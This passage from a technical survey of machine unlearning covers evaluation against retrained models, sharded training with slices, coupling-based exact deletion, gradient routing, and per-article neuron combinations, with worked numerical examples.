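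The estimate is only approximate in a real network. On a model with about 1 billion parameters, it recovered about 80% of the true difference on the forget set, but it also changed predictions about authors the model had never seen. SHIFT therefore uses the estimate only to set new predictions for the forget set, keeps predictions on the retain set fixed, and repeats the process several times. Across the TOFU tests, the resulting models were on average 3.7 times closer to the retrained model than models produced by the best of eleven other methods.

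SHIFT needs a copy of the model from before it learned the forget set. For material from pretraining, that could mean going back to the random starting weights, and restoring everything else the model had learned would amount to full retraining.

Fine-tuned facts may also be unusually easy to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that in models that handle both images and text, knowledge added by fine-tuning was lost much faster during unlearning than knowledge from pretraining. A good result on TOFU is therefore weak evidence that a method can remove facts a model learned from the web.

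*Divergence Decoding* (2026) reports MUSE results as the unlearned model's distance from the retrained model, as a percentage of the original model's distance. A perfect match scores 0%, and a method that does nothing scores 100%.

Sometimes researchers know what a retrained model would do without training one. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, used a test that adds random noise to the training data. A model that never trained on the noise should show no statistical trace of it, so the target for unlearning is zero trace. Their method, PINT, reduces the statistical dependence between the model's internal activations and the words that follow in the forget set. It was the only method they compared that made the noise undetectable while leaving the model almost as useful as before.

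For WMDP, Shkabrii and colleagues set the target at 25%, the score from random guessing. But on the full set of WMDP biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored 40% and 41%, compared with 53% for the unfiltered one. Some of the filtered models' margin above 25% may come from documents the filters missed, but much of it probably comes from general biology knowledge and informed guessing, which a model retrained without the material would also have. An unlearned model that scores 25% on those questions is therefore probably scoring well below a model that never saw the material.

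## Can training be arranged so that later deletion is faithful?

Most of the methods so far start from a model whose developer made no plans for deletion. A developer who expects deletion requests can prepare during training, either by saving information that later deletions will need or by limiting which parts of the model each record can affect. Trimming extreme gradients is a simple way to prepare, but it works by ignoring unusual records.

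### Splitting the data into shards

Bourtoule and colleagues divide the training data at random into equal parts, called shards, and train a separate model on each. For a new case, each model predicts a label, and the system outputs the most common one. Each record appears in only one shard, so deleting it requires retraining only one model.

The owner also divides each shard into slices. The owner trains the shard's model on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, saving the weights before adding each slice. Suppose a patient's record is in slice 30 of 50 in shard 7 of 20. When the patient withdraws, the owner deletes the record, loads the weights saved just before slice 30 was added, and repeats the training from there. This takes about 66% of the computation for shard 7, or 3.3% of the total. For a random record, sharding alone makes deletion 20 times as fast as full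 retraining, and dividing each shard into 50 slices makes it about 30 times as fast.

This is exact unlearning for any kind of model, because the owner repeats all the training that the record could have affected. The standard of comparison, however, is the same sharded system retrained without the record, not a single model trained on all the remaining data. The guarantee also assumes that people decide whether to withdraw without looking at the models. If everyone whose record the first model had memorized asked to leave, the first shard might end up almost empty, which would almost never happen with a fresh random split.

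The savings shrink quickly when the owner handles requests in batches, because random requests fall in different shards. With K requests and 20 shards, the expected share of shards that need retraining is 1 − (19/20)^K.

| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Speed-up over one full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 1.6 |
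| 60 | 19.1 | 1.05 |

Handling the requests one at a time still takes 20 times less computation than fully retraining after each one. But 20 such deletions take about as much computation as a single full retraining that removes all 20 records.

In Bourtoule and colleagues' experiments with 20 shards and 50 slices, deletion was 4.6 times as fast as retraining for 8 requests on shopping records, and 2.5 times as fast for 18 requests on house-number images. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. For 39 requests on ImageNet, deletion was only 1.4 times as fast, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 points. Bourtoule and colleagues attribute this loss to the small number of images per class, which is about 64 in an ImageNet shard, compared with about 3,000 in a house-number shard.

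Accuracy falls most on rare kinds, because only one of the 20 models trains on a singleton. If the other 19 classify similar cases as a more common kind, they outvote it. A kind needs about 14 examples before more than half of the shards can be expected to contain one. In Feldman's Zipf example, voting could lose much of the seven points of accuracy that memorizing singletons provides. Starting every shard's model from one pretrained on public data reduces the loss, to about four points with ten shards of CIFAR-100, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the pretraining data.

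An owner who can predict which people will withdraw their data can store those people's records together. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated three countries, one of which supplied 10% of the data but about half of the expected withdrawal requests. Sorting records by probability of withdrawal reduced expected retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. They warn that this sorting may make predictions less fair if people from groups that a model disadvantages are more likely to withdraw.

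### Checking whether the old model is still valid

Ullah and colleagues avoid most retraining by checking whether the existing model can also serve as a random draw from the retrained distribution. Their method relies on *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max_W |P(W) − Q(W)|.

Their training methods are *ρ-TV-stable*, which means one record changes the distribution of models by at most ρ on this measure. For example, suppose training can produce only three models.

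| Model | Probability with the record | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 45% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 25% |

The total variation distance is 5%. After a deletion request, an owner who has model B or C keeps it. An owner who has model A keeps it with probability 90% and otherwise switches to C. The final probabilities of A, B and C are 45%, 30% and 25%, the same as if the owner had retrained, but the model changes only 5% of the time. A rule that links draws from two distributions in this way is called a *coupling*. No coupling can change the model with probability below the total variation distance.

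Owners can't list every model that a real training run might produce, so they need a coupling based on the run's history. In Ullah and colleagues' simpler method, each step uses a random batch, and the owner logs which records it contains. If the deleted record was never used, the run is already a valid run on the remaining data. Otherwise, the owner restarts from the first step that used it.

Suppose a dataset has a million records and training uses only 10,000 of them. A given record has about a 1% chance of having been used, so about 99% of deletions need no retraining. If training instead makes ten passes through the data, almost every record has been used and almost every deletion request requires retraining.

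This trade-off applies to every exact method. The memorization score compares the probabilities of a single event, so it can't exceed the total variation distance. If a singleton has a score of 0.9, an exact method must change the model at least 90% of the time when someone deletes that singleton. An owner who wants to retrain for at most 1% of requests, no matter which record is deleted, must keep every score at or below 0.01. In the Zipf example, this gives up nearly all of the seven points.

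Ullah and colleagues' second method adds Gaussian noise to the gradient at every step. For each step that used the deleted record, the owner substitutes another random record and recalculates the average gradient. The owner then checks whether the noisy gradient actually used could plausibly have come from the new average.

For example, suppose the old average is 0, the new one is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the noisy gradient was 0.5, it is more likely under the new average than under the old one, so the owner keeps the step. If it was −0.5, it is only 0.946 times as likely under the new average, so the owner keeps the step with probability 94.6%. In the other 5.4% of cases, the owner reflects the value about the midpoint of the two averages, which turns −0.5 into 0.6, and retrains from that step. Averaged over all values of the noise, the check fails about 4% of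 the time.

Checking each step separately causes more retraining than necessary. If the record appeared in ten such steps, at least one check would fail 33% of the time, although the total variation distance between the two ten-step histories would be only 12.6%. Ullah and colleagues leave open how to construct the best coupling efficiently.

If deleting an unusual record shifts one average gradient by three standard deviations of the noise, the check fails 87% of the time. Adding more noise would make the check fail less often, but it would also make it harder for the model to learn from that record.

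For convex losses, the error bounds are proportional to 1/√(ρn) for the simpler method and (√d/(ρn))^(4/5) for the noisy one, where n is the number of records and d is the number of weights. With a million records and ρ = 0.01, the first expression is 0.01. The second is 0.004 for 100 weights but 0.025 for 10,000, so the noisy method is better only for small models. Both methods still delete data exactly from neural networks, but the error bounds don't apply there, so the owner has to measure accuracy by experiment.

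The saved history provides information that forget-only methods lack, but it can be very large. Saving a billion weights at each of 100,000 steps would take 400 terabytes, although the simpler method can work without saved weights. The history also contains information about the deleted person, so Ullah and colleagues require the history, as well as the model, to have the same distribution as if the record had never been in the training data.

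### Confining a topic to removable parameters

Sharding limits each record to one complete model, which prevents the models from learning together. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) instead trains one model but controls which parts each example can change. The model makes its predictions in the usual way. During the update, a mask multiplies the gradients by numbers chosen for that example, usually 0 or 1, so that only some parts learn from it.

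To prepare for removing a topic, a developer can add extra neurons to the model, direct learning about the topic into them, and delete them after training. Cloud and colleagues did this with a small model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about 20% of the data. After deleting the neurons, they trained the model briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

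Routing can also capture related material that nobody labelled. In another test, Cloud and colleagues restricted learning about the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal activations. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, an effect they call *absorption*. Absorption helps when labels are incomplete, but deletion could then also remove related knowledge that a retrained model would have.

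The successor method in *Beyond Data Filtering* separates the parts of the model more strictly. Examples labelled for removal can change only a small dedicated set of weights, while unlabelled examples change all the model's weights. The developer switches the dedicated weights off while training on examples labelled as safe, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.

A simple calculation helps explain absorption. Suppose a model's skill at Spanish is a + b, where a comes from shared weights and b from dedicated ones, and training raises the total towards 1. Labelled Spanish text changes only b, while the 20% that is unlabelled changes both equally. When the total reaches 1, b is 0.83 and a is 0.17, because most of the text is labelled and changes only b. Deleting b leaves a skill of 0.17. If the developer had filtered out the labelled text instead, the unlabelled text could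 have raised a to 1.

In a test on stories in English and Spanish, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. After the developers removed the weights dedicated to Spanish, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. Gradient measurements suggest that unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the dedicated weights, which had already specialised in Spanish.

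The same paper reports an experiment that removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. The weights dedicated to biology belonged to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden neurons in each layer. After these weights were removed, the model predicted biology articles worse than models trained on filtered data, and it took as long to relearn biology as the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. Matching the general performance of ordinary training took about 5% more computation.

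The method may also have captured what the model learned about biology from articles with other labels. This helps to remove the subject but makes the model a worse match for one retrained without the labelled articles. Absorption seems to depend on resemblance to labelled text, so an unlabelled document unlike the labelled ones would probably affect the shared weights, although the experiments didn't test this.

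Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained one model with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching these modules on or off gives 16 combinations from a single training run. When the training data was fully labeled, models with modules removed performed similarly to models trained on filtered data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

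When half of the training data had no labels, the modular model predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data predicted them as well as the ordinary model did after 85%. But removing a module doesn't remove everything the model learned from that module's data, because half of the batches on the four special subjects in the main experiment also updated the shared weights.

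Larger tests have so far added removable parts to existing models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used models with up to 32 billion parameters but kept the pretrained weights fixed, so this form of routing can't remove anything learned in pretraining.

### Six million removable articles

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, give each document its own combination of neurons, since a separate module for each would require far too many parameters. They trained a billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 shared neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article uses 100 neurons from the pool, selected by a random-number generator seeded with the article's title.

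Two articles have on average 1.25 pool neurons in common, and each pool neuron serves about 75,000 articles. Each article therefore has its own combination of pool neurons, although other articles also use every neuron in it. Every article updates the shared neurons, and these updates tend to overwrite a fact that only one article states. The article's pool neurons are subject to far less interference, so they learn the fact first, which leaves little training pressure to store it in the shared neurons. Facts that many articles repeat accumulate in the shared neurons. This separation happens during training, so nobody has to label which facts are unique to an article.

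To unlearn an article, the owner stops the model from using that article's combination. In the tests, the model instead used the one for the most similar other article. Ghosal and colleagues turned facts from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than it gave plausible wrong answers on average. They compared the results with those of a model retrained without the articles.

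| Type of fact | Retrained model | After switching off the article's neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to the article, and not predictable from other data | Not known | Mostly lost |
| Stated only in the article, but predictable from other data | Known | Kept |
| Stated in several articles | Known | Kept |

The average scores were close to the retrained model's for all three types of fact. This is good evidence of selective removal, although a few facts could remain without changing the averages much. By contrast, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization reduced knowledge of shared facts about as fast as knowledge of facts specific to the article.

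In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source among about 5,000 groups of web pages. With the books' neurons switched off, the model matched one trained without the books in its loss on their text and in its answers to questions about them. It also relearned the books at about the same rate. By contrast, after negative preference optimization, an ordinary model recovered them within ten training steps.

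These results don't make the weights equivalent to those of a retrained model. Switching off an article's combination of neurons leaves its weights in place, and anyone with the model and the article's title could switch it on again. The owner can instead permanently set the article's neurons to zero, but other articles use them too. Each deletion of this kind removes 1.25% of the remaining pool on average, so about half would be left after 55 deletions.

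The design had little effect on general ability. The model averaged 56.0% on four standard tests, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model. How well it recalls rare facts depends on how many neurons each article gets. In a smaller experiment, the average ratio of the probability of right answers to that of wrong answers rose from about 1 with 50 neurons per article to 5.8 with 250. To use a rare fact, the model must also select the right article based on the prompt. The current version selects only one, so it may fail on a question that combines rare facts from two articles.

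### What the owner has to decide before training

Sharding and saved histories provide proofs, while the evidence for confinement comes from comparisons with filtered or retrained models.

| Design | Guarantee | What the owner keeps | Cost in the experiments or theory | Needed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shards and slices | Exact, for the sharded system | Retained data and 1,000 sets of weights for 20 shards of 50 slices | Under 2 points of accuracy on simple tasks, 19 on ImageNet | Nothing about the requests, although good predictions help |
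| Saved training history | Exact, including the history | Retained data and a record of every step | Error grows as the permitted retraining rate falls | The permitted retraining rate |
| Dedicated weights for a topic | No proof | The model | About 5% more computation | The topic, with labels for much of the relevant data |
| A combination of neurons per source | No proof | The model and the list of sources | No clear loss on general tests | The boundaries of each source |

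The last column matters most when a request differs from what the owner expected. Suppose a developer has to remove a biology fact that appears in 20 papers and nowhere else. With random sharding, the developer can delete the fact exactly but must retrain about 13 of 20 shards. With a removable biology component, the developer can delete the fact only by deleting the rest of biology too.

If each paper has its own combination of neurons, switching off all 20 combinations may not remove the fact the papers repeat, because it may also be stored in the shared neurons. A model retrained without the papers would never have been trained on that fact. Treating the 20 papers as one source could solve this, as it did for the Harry Potter books, but the developer would have to group them before training. Ghosal and colleagues tested only deletion requests that matched the original sources, and they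 describe other requests as an open problem.
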